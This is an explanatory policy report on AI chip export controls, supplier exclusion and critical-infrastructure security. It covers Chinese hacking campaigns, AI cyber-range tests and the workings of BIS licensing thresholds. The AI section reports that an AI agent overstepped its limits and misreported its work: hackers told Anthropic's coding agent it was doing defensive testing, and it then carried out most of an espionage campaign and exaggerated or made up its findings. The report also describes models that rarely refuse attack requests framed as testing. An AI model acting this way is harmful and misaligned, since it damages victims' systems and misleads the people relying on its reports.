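# AI Chip Export Controls and Economic Security Measures as Protection for Critical Infrastructure

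## What is being protected, from whom, and with which tools?

AI chip export controls require companies to get a government license before sending certain processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022, and some of its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The same governments keep Chinese equipment and Chinese owners out of power grids, telecom networks, ports and data centers. They describe both policies as economic security, which means protecting a country's technology, supply chains and essential systems from pressure or harm by other states.

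A telecom company that removes a Chinese router changes its own network, whereas barring Nvidia from selling a processor in Beijing changes no network outside China. Any protection from the sales ban has to come from its effect on potential attackers. Export controls could therefore limit China's computing power (the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models) and still leave critical systems such as water utilities as easy to compromise as before.

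### Two official lists

Congress defined critical infrastructure in US law in 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The definition covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The federal agency in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sorts these systems into 16 sectors. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists energy, water, communications, transportation, finance, healthcare, information technology, nuclear power, chemicals, dams, food and agriculture, emergency services, critical manufacturing, government facilities, the defense industry and commercial facilities.

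Officials have struggled to turn such a broad definition into a usable inventory. The Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and government inspectors found petting zoos and water parks in it. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier, but CISA itself told auditors that the results were of little use. The Congressional Research Service notes that, partly for this reason, planners have shifted some of their effort from guarding single assets to keeping a function such as electricity supply going when an asset fails.

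Japan's list is shorter and has more legal force. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Essential Infrastructure System and Required Information* (2025) names electricity, gas, oil, water, railways, trucking, sea cargo, port transport, air transport, airports, telecommunications, broadcasting, the post, financial services and credit cards. In March 2026 the cabinet proposed adding medical services, according to MLex's *Japanese cabinet approves draft bill to amend Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026). Parliament has since passed the bill, but the medical provision is not yet in force. In the United States, CISA mostly coordinates voluntary partnerships, since private companies own much of the infrastructure, whereas in Japan a company designated by its minister must notify the government before it installs key equipment or hires an outside firm to maintain it. According to Hamamoto's *Japan's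 Economic Security Promotion Act Amendment (2026, Act No. 38)* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company, ministers had designated 258 operators by July 2026.

Neither country lists data centers separately, although the AI industry now depends on them and governments increasingly treat them as essential.

### From whom, and by what route

China is the main concern, though governments differ in how openly they say so. Reuters, in *Japan passes bill to guard sensitive technology*, described Japan's 2022 law as "primarily aimed at China". The EU uses more neutral language. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-Presidents Vestager and Dombrovskis on Economic Security Strategy*, the two called the EU's approach "country-agnostic" but said officials would apply a "geopolitical filter", and they mentioned Russia in connection with energy and China in connection with technology.

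A foreign state can compromise a critical system by four routes. The most familiar is a break-in through a software flaw that the maker missed or the operator never repaired. An attacker can do this from anywhere in the world, without any business relationship with the victim. Some intruders steal data, while others stay inside the system so that they can disrupt it later. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) includes this second kind of intrusion into infrastructure among its risks.

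Equipment can also come with remote access built in. The Commission's example is the solar inverter, which converts a panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. Many inverters connect to the internet, and someone with remote control of enough of them could change or stop their electricity output. The manufacturer would not need an undiscovered security flaw to do this, because it may already have a legitimate channel for updates and maintenance. Article 52 of the Government of Japan's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022) addresses the same risk by having ministers check whether someone outside Japan is highly likely to use a piece of equipment to interfere with a service.

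An investor who buys a port operator or a telecom company lawfully acquires its data and a say in its decisions. The Commission also worries about purchases of firms whose technology monitors energy infrastructure, because the buyer would see operating data from plants it does not own.

Finally, a state can threaten to cut off supply or service, which works without anyone touching the system. The Commission treats it as a warning sign when a single foreign country or its operators control at least 60 percent of the EU's supply of a good or service. It is concerned about raw materials, ordinary chips, and digital services that a provider could switch off remotely.

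The routes overlap in practice. Europe's growing reliance on one source of inverters creates risks of sabotage and supply cut-off, and the Commission lists both.

### What governments mean by economic security

Japan has written economic security into law. *Japan's Economic Statecraft* (Amano, 2023) traces the term to the government of Yoshihide Suga in 2020 and 2021, after some years of scattered discussion. Suga's successor, Fumio Kishida, convened a council on the subject in November 2021, and parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act the following year. The act covers stable supply of critical products, protection of essential infrastructure services, support for critical technologies, and secrecy for sensitive patents. Parliament widened it on 10 June 2026 to let the government absorb losses on strategic projects abroad (Jiji Press, *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz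 Projects Abroad*, 2026).

The EU followed with the European Commission's *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023), which lists four kinds of risk: fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, technology leakage, and economic coercion. Advanced chips and AI come under technology leakage because they could strengthen another country's military and intelligence services. Since the EU treats infrastructure as a separate category, a chip restriction is not, on its face, a measure to protect power grids, and anyone who justifies it that way has to explain the connection. By December 2025 the Commission had taken a harder tone, writing that governments and industry must be readier to accept economic costs in return for fewer vulnerabilities.

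US law has included "national economic security" in its definition of critical infrastructure since 2001. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) has a section on economic security, which the administration calls "fundamental to national security". The section covers balanced trade, supply chains, reindustrialization, the defense industry, energy and finance. Export controls appear in a separate passage on allies, where the administration offers better trade terms and shared technology to countries that align their controls with American ones. American officials therefore use the term for many concerns, including tariffs and trade deficits, that have little to do with protecting facilities such as water plants from intruders.

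### Matching tools to threats

Governments rely mainly on four tools, and each fits some routes better than others.

| Tool | What governments do | Compromise it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Require a license before AI chips or chipmaking machines go to certain places, buyers or uses | Break-in, and only indirectly, if attackers end up with less computing power |
| Supplier exclusion | Ban equipment, software or services from named companies or countries in critical systems | Access or sabotage through equipment; sometimes cut-off, if the banned supplier was dominant |
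| Investment screening | Review foreign purchases of companies, and block them or set conditions | Ownership or control of an operator |
| Agreement between states | Align their rules and develop alternative sources of supply | Cut-off of supply; also closes gaps in the other tools |

Investment screening is spreading. Japan amended its foreign investment law in June 2026 to create a review body modeled on the US committee that vets foreign takeovers, according to Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026). The international agreement most relevant to chips is Pax Silica, under which a US-led group of states has cooperated on AI supply chains since December 2025.

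None of these tools stops a break-in directly. Operators do that through ordinary cybersecurity, by repairing known flaws, controlling who can log in and watching their networks. The EU has separate laws for this. Export controls can affect break-ins only by limiting the computers available to attackers, so the argument for them depends on what AI chips do and who can withhold them.

### Why a few governments can restrict AI chips

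WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines these chips as "high-performance processors used to train and run AI models". An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by those numbers and adds up the results, many billions of times over. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once and finish far sooner than an ordinary processor.

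Memory matters as much as computing speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so an operator needs thirteen of them just to hold the model. American officials focused their controls on processors until December 2024, when they extended them to the high-speed memory in AI chips, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

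Training a model and running it place different demands on chips. In training, engineers feed the model enormous quantities of text or other data, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of closely connected chips. The parameters stay fixed once training ends. Producing each answer takes far less computation than training does, but the total grows with the number of answers, so a large service can use more computation running a model than training it.

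A shortage of chips can thus limit how good a model a country's laboratories can train, or how many copies they can run at once. A hacking group that only wants to run a model can avoid the cost of training one by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters.

Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used ones and has spent nearly two decades on the software that programmers use with them, which makes switching to a rival expensive. Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the manufacturing, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars and need years of practice to produce enough working chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.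 At each stage, high costs and the importance of experience draw customers to the leader and make it hard for challengers to earn enough to catch up.

A handful of governments can therefore restrict the whole chain, chiefly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, along with Japan and South Korea, where other makers of machines and memory are based. The United States has extended its controls furthest, claiming authority under its foreign direct product rule over goods made abroad with American technology. Since December 2024, according to Mondaq, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the controls, has presumed that every chipmaking machine contains some American-origin chip, which brings nearly all such machines under the rule. These governments' control of the chain is strong but incomplete, because Huawei designs its own AI chips, the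 Ascend line, and Chinese factories can make them.

### Four claims

The case for treating these measures as protection for critical infrastructure rests on four claims, three of which link chips to break-ins step by step.

The argument begins with the claim that controls reduce China's computing power. This is the stated purpose of the newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's aim to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". The claim can be true even if China's computing power grows every year, because the right comparison is with what China would have had without controls. Smuggling, computing power rented abroad and Chinese-made chips all weaken the controls' effect, by amounts that have to be measured.

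Another argument for the controls is that limiting a country's computing power weakens its means of attack. When BIS announced the first controls in October 2022, it cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*. By December 2024 it had added the use of AI to develop cyber weapons, as reported in RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024). However, a government can decide who gets the remaining computing power. If, purely for illustration, state hackers need one percent of a country's computing power, halving the total still leaves fifty times what they need, and the loss falls on commercial companies instead. The argument is stronger if good attack tools require the largest models, because the hackers would then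 need much more computing power.

The last step in the argument is that weaker means of attack lead to fewer compromises. This could be false even if all the earlier steps are true. If intruders mostly get in with stolen passwords and flaws that operators have left unrepaired for years, they don't need better tools, and taking those tools away would change little. It would matter much more if AI is starting to find new flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

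All three must hold for chip controls to protect anything by this route. If each has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is about 34 percent.

The remaining claim, that excluding Chinese suppliers removes a way into the network, does not depend on the chain or involve AI chips. A manufacturer cannot sabotage a network through equipment that is not in it. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because an attacker who loses access through a friendly supplier may instead exploit flaws in the replacement equipment. It depends on how often the supplier's access was the easier route and on whether the operator runs the new equipment any better than the old.

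## How are critical systems broken into, and what does AI computing power add?

Much of the official worry about break-ins comes from two hacking campaigns that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state. Volt Typhoon entered American utilities and stayed there, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. Salt Typhoon spied on telecom networks. Both were active before AI could do much of a hacker's work, so they are a useful baseline for judging what computing power adds.

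### Two campaigns without AI

According to CISA (2024) and its partner agencies, Volt Typhoon's hackers sought access to IT networks so that they could disrupt or destroy American critical infrastructure during a major crisis or conflict. TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, reported confirmed victims in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. The hackers had access to some targets for five years, since about 2019, according to TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*. They used the administrative tools already on their victims' computers, a practice called "living off the land". Employees use the same tools every day, so the intruders are hard to spot.

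The agencies inferred the hackers' purpose from their behavior. A water utility holds few secrets worth years of spying, so the hackers were more likely preparing for sabotage.

Salt Typhoon is a more conventional espionage campaign. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory signed by agencies from thirteen countries, dates the activity to at least 2021. The hackers mainly targeted the large routers that carry telecom companies' traffic, but also entered government, transport, hotel and military networks. Combined data from phone companies, hotels and transport firms could let Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world. The agencies linked the campaign to three named Chinese companies that sell cyber services to China's army and Ministry of State Security.

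China denies responsibility for both campaigns, and a Chinese government cyber agency has accused the United States of inventing Volt Typhoon. Outsiders can't fully verify who was responsible, because the American agencies and their allies publish technical traces of the intrusions but little of the intelligence that led them to blame China.

### Whose equipment failed?

The Salt Typhoon hackers had "considerable success" using publicly known flaws, and the agencies had not seen them use a previously unknown one. The flaws that the agencies listed were in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and one of the Cisco flaws had been public since 2018. The agencies suspected that the hackers might also target products from Fortinet, Juniper, Microsoft, SonicWall, Nokia and Sierra Wireless, none of which is Chinese. They did not have a full picture, however,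 and called the hackers' ways of first getting in a "critical information gap".

In January 2024 the US Justice Department said that most of the hijacked routers Volt Typhoon used to disguise its traffic were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* first advises operators to patch internet-facing equipment, starting with the products the group often exploits. CISA also urges stronger logins, better record-keeping and a plan for retiring products that their makers no longer support.

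The known weak points were therefore mostly neglected Western products, and a ban on Chinese suppliers would not have fixed them. But this doesn't show that Chinese equipment is safe, because the largest American carriers use little of it and hackers in their networks mostly encounter American routers. Investigators looking for exploited flaws might also miss interference through a manufacturer's own update channel.

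AI chips played no part in the start of either campaign. Volt Typhoon was inside some targets by about 2019 and Salt Typhoon was active by 2021, both before the United States first imposed chip controls on China in October 2022.

### An American model run from outside

In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes the first publicly reported campaign in which AI did most of the hacking. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

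*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the hackers built a control program around Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that can run commands, look at the results and choose its next step. They told the agent it was doing defensive security testing. It then searched for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

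The campaign had about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its work. Most of the tools were unsophisticated and freely available. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures the amount of work, not its difficulty, since people still chose the targets and built the control program.

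The hackers needed no AI chips of their own because they sent instructions over the internet to a model running on computers that an American company controlled. No limit on chip sales to China would have stopped them, but Anthropic could stop them by closing their accounts. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI agents rather than for technical skill. The US government has restricted the models themselves once, in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get licenses before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced ones.

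### Tests on simulated networks

Real hacking campaigns are a poor way to measure progress, because the targets differ and hackers don't publish their failures. Government testers instead build imitation company networks, called cyber ranges, and have different AI models attack the same one.

Woodward and Rogoyski report March 2026 findings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor from eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The models did badly at taking unfamiliar software apart to see how it works, and defenders could detect their noisy attacks fairly easily.

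Those results were out of date within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated network called The Last Ones. An attacker must take 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of that model succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a harder network that no model had solved before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the tests began with the attacker already inside.

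AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend. AISI has few very long tasks, and the best models now complete nearly all of them, so it can no longer measure exactly how far their abilities extend.

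The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which AISI reported on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It simulates a research company with much stronger security, and its builders left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

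Several conditions favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach inner systems sooner than intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organizations use. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably breach any well-defended organization. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

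AI models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a perfect score on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored 52 percent on avoiding detection, against 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Volt Typhoon's access was valuable because it went unnoticed for years. For that kind of operation, current AI seems less useful than its success in simulated attacks suggests.

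### ARTEX and the attack on the European Commission

Attackers can now get much of this ability for free. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. A spokesperson confirmed the attack on 19 November and called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission said only that the tool was publicly available. Politico reported that it was ARTEX and that the EU institutions' own cybersecurity team had identified it.

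ARTEX connects an AI model to hacking software and lets the model run the attack. The Wall Street Journal has identified its developer as a Chinese engineer, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026). The developer denies responsibility for crimes others commit with the tool. The developer's identity is the only publicly known link to China, and it is weak evidence of who the attackers are, since anyone could download ARTEX. The European Commission's spokesperson refused to say who was behind the attack on its systems, according to *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (Help Net Security, 2026).

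The FBI has found many different groups using ARTEX since August 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists victims in energy, telecommunications, healthcare, finance and government, among other sectors. Some attackers went from choosing a target to holding high-level access in under three hours. One group stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies still circulate, and in early November researchers could see more than 1,600 installations from the open internet.

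ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect one. They can choose leading American models, but the Chinese DeepSeek Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. These models are cheap and fairly capable, and they rarely refuse a request that the user describes as security testing.

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but the attacks can still do serious harm. A week after an "AI-enabled" attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, some of the department's services were still offline, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

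### One attack against one training run

How much would a shortage of chips hamper such attackers? A rough calculation gives the scale. OpenAI has not published the size of its models, so assume one with a trillion parameters. To process a token, a computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 2 × 10¹² in total. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would then need:

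73.1 million tokens × 2 × 10¹² operations per token ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations

Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it reaches a fifth of that speed in practice, the attack takes about 200 chip-hours. The thirteen H100s needed to hold a model of this size would fit in two standard AI servers and finish in about 16 hours.

Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, takes as much computing as 68,000 of these attacks. At the same speed per chip, it would keep about 6,400 H100s busy for three months, and a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and failed runs.

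| Activity | Operations | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One attack of 73.1 million tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 13 for 16 hours |
| 1,000 such attacks a day | 1.5 × 10²³ a day | About 8,500, constantly |
| Training one model | 10²⁵ | About 6,400 for three months |
| A chat service with 100 million daily users, at 10,000 tokens each | 2 × 10²⁴ a day | About 116,000, constantly |

If a chip-hour rents for $2, the single attack costs about $400 and the training run about $28 million. AISI's bill of $168 suggests the attack estimate is, if anything, too high. Possible reasons are that many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and that providers avoid repeating some computation when a model rereads the same text.

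A chip shortage therefore hurts companies that train models or serve millions of customers, but would barely affect a state hacking team with one target. Mass attacks fall in between. A group attacking a thousand networks a day with a very large model would need more chips than the training run does, but with a model that has a twentieth as many active parameters, it would need only about 400. Searching large amounts of software for unknown flaws could also take a lot of computing power. AISI gave its models up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that they would probably do even better with more, so having more chips can make an attacker somewhat more successful.

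These figures apply only if the attacker already has a good enough model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although it is only slightly older than the models that always did. A shortage that slowed training in China could therefore hinder hackers indirectly by delaying better models.

They have other sources, however. The 2025 campaign used an American model as an online service, and other hackers can run open-weight models themselves. AISI has found that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months, and Haigh expects some to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has already completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Chinese companies now lead in releasing open-weight models, so if chip controls slow their training, the controls could also delay when criminals everywhere get more capable tools. They would only delay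 this access, and the delay would be shorter if developers elsewhere released equally capable models.

### Old weaknesses at a new scale

Many security specialists think the attention to AI is misplaced. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings, and that the AI-run campaigns seen by August 2026 relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services needlessly open to the internet. In their view, AI had not yet given attackers access to organizations with sound security. If they are right, an operator gains far more from fixing its own network than from any restriction on Chinese computing power.

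The Zero Energy result weakens part of this argument, because nobody had planted the routes that the models found into a hardened network. Even so, the router mistake that helped them was of a kind that real organizations often make.

The stronger argument is that AI lets attackers examine more targets. A small utility with an outdated router may have escaped so far only because skilled hackers are scarce and had better targets. Suppose, for illustration, that one utility in twenty has a weakness that an intruder could exploit. A team that can examine 100 utilities a year will break into five. If AI agents let the same team examine 10,000, it will break into 500, even though no utility has become weaker and the hackers have learned nothing new. The NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without much changing what the attackers want (*The impact of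 AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

Speed matters as much as volume. Repairing a flaw a week after learning of it was once reasonably quick. Some ARTEX users have gained high-level access in under three hours, and the NCSC now tells organizations to fix flaws within hours, not days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledged that the rest of his advice was not new either and said that the tools to defend against AI-powered attacks already exist.

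They are difficult to apply. A power or water company may have to halt a process to update the computer that controls it, and some of its equipment may be too old to update at all. The NCSC advises organizations to take internet-facing systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside.

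## How do the controls on selling AI chips work?

Chip controls limit which chips China can buy. An exporter must establish what a chip can do, where it is going, who is buying it and how the buyer intends to use it. If any of these facts triggers a license requirement, the exporter must apply to BIS before shipping.

Suppose that a data center company in Dubai orders a server containing eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

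### Scoring the chip

The exporter starts by classifying the chip. BIS keeps a control list on which each kind of item has a code, and it created the code 3A090 for AI chips in October 2022. A chip belongs there if its total processing performance (TPP) is high enough. The first version of this score relied on the word "operations", which companies complained had no consistent meaning. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency therefore switched to a formula:

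TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it lets officials compare a chip that does many rough calculations with one that does fewer precise ones.

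The H100 can do 494.75 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and gets the same score. With 32-bit numbers it scores only about 2,100, but exporters have to use the highest result. BIS ignores the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

A score of 4,800 is enough to put a chip in the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, and the H100 scores more than three times that. The server falls under a matching code for computers because it contains the chips. One company asked BIS to exempt civilian products that contained a single controlled chip. BIS refused because exporters could have used the exemption to get around the rule by building the chips into larger machines.

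### Destination, buyer and purpose

Next the exporter looks up the destination. In October 2022 BIS required licenses for AI chips going to China. A year later it added the other countries under a US arms embargo, and countries on its lists for national security or missile proliferation concerns, apart from some close partners. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through those countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 40 countries before November 2026, when BIS added five more. The United Arab Emirates was among the 40, so the Dubai order needs a license.

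The exporter also has to find out who owns the buyer. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and since October 2023 it has required a license for sales anywhere in the world to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. Selling an H100 to the Paris office of a Beijing company requires a license, but selling one to an independent French company does not.

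Some buyers are on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a license. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who is on it. They can add an entry by majority vote but must agree unanimously to change or remove one.

Finally, the exporter considers how the goods will be used. It needs a license if it knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a machine capable of 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s would reach that level, so the eight in the Dubai server fall far short. BIS can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a license if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will be put to a forbidden use.

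After the exporter applies, the decision depends heavily on the buyer's nationality. Under the October 2023 rule, officials presume they will approve the Dubai sale if the company is locally owned and deny it if the parent is Chinese, but they can decide otherwise if the applicant persuades them. For some less powerful chips, the exporter can instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objects. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since softened the policy for certain chips by moving sales to China and Macau to case-by-case review.

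The controls cover civilian buyers in China, such as online retailers, as well as military ones, such as army laboratories. BIS did not limit them to the military and its suppliers because such rules generally depend on the exporter knowing about the military use, and BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian and military research, makes it too hard to identify purely civilian sales.

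### Why American rules reach a factory in Taiwan

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, so a chip could go to China without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule gives BIS jurisdiction over such chips. BIS had used an earlier version of the rule against Huawei, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a version specifically for AI chips.

A foreign-made chip falls under this rule if it meets three conditions:

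- It is fast enough for the 3A090 code, or goes into a computer that is under control for the same reason.
- It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a factory where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product.
- The seller knows that it is going to a restricted destination.

Almost any advanced chip meets the condition about American technology, because chip designers use American design software and TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. The designer's nationality makes no difference, so a Chinese company cannot simply design its own AI chip, order it from TSMC and import it.

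BIS applied a broader version of the rule to 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. For them, the rule covers foreign-made goods produced with the specified American technology, whatever the speed of the chip. BIS explained that ordinary export controls would not stop the supply of many supercomputer parts, because they rely on American technology but are made abroad.

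Taiwan did not have to pass a law for the controls to work, because TSMC cannot run its factories without American suppliers and the United States could cut it off from them. That threat has little force against a Chinese factory that already owns its machines and does not expect to buy more. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning may deter companies outside China, but Huawei's customers at home have less reason to obey.

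A manufacturer that wants to comply may still not know who will end up with a chip, because its customer can be a small design firm acting for somebody else. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make. Factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless, for example, a designer that BIS trusts ordered it or it has too few transistors to be one.

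### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the first limits

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a license only if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters in training because thousands of chips share the work and constantly send each other results.

Nvidia's main AI chips at the time, the A100 and the H100, exceeded both limits. Lowering either figure was enough to comply, and Nvidia lowered the connection speed. It began selling the A800 in China about a month after the rule came out and the H800 in 2023. For AI work, these were the A100 and H100 with slower connections.

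| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | License for China, October 2022 rule | License for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |

A slower link between chips reduces performance less than the figures suggest, because engineers can let a chip calculate while it waits for data and can divide a model among chips in ways that need less communication. BIS concluded that chips that its first limits did not cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

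In October 2023 it therefore removed the link-speed criterion, so that a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a license. That covered the A800 and the H800, but companies could still have sold chips that scored slightly less than 4,800, and Chinese customers could have made up the difference by buying more of them. Four chips with a quarter of the H100's speed do the same arithmetic as one H100.

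BIS closed this gap with a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the score and a quarter of the area, so cutting a powerful chip into pieces doesn't lower its density. Adding cheap, older silicon doesn't lower it either, because BIS counts only the parts that use modern transistors.

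These are the October 2023 limits for data center chips:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density limit makes it expensive, but still possible, to replace one powerful chip with several weaker ones. A chip with a quarter of the H100's speed, or a TPP of 3,958, would need an area of at least 669 square millimeters to keep its density below 5.92. Four of these chips would match one H100 but use more than three times as much silicon. They would still fall into the less powerful category of chips, whose sales to China BIS wanted to review.

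BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* describes the new measure as a way to "preempt future workarounds", but it did not end them. A chip that scored just under 2,400 still needed no license if its silicon was large enough, and Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to score 2,368. Designers can aim just below any published limit, so BIS has to keep moving the limits.

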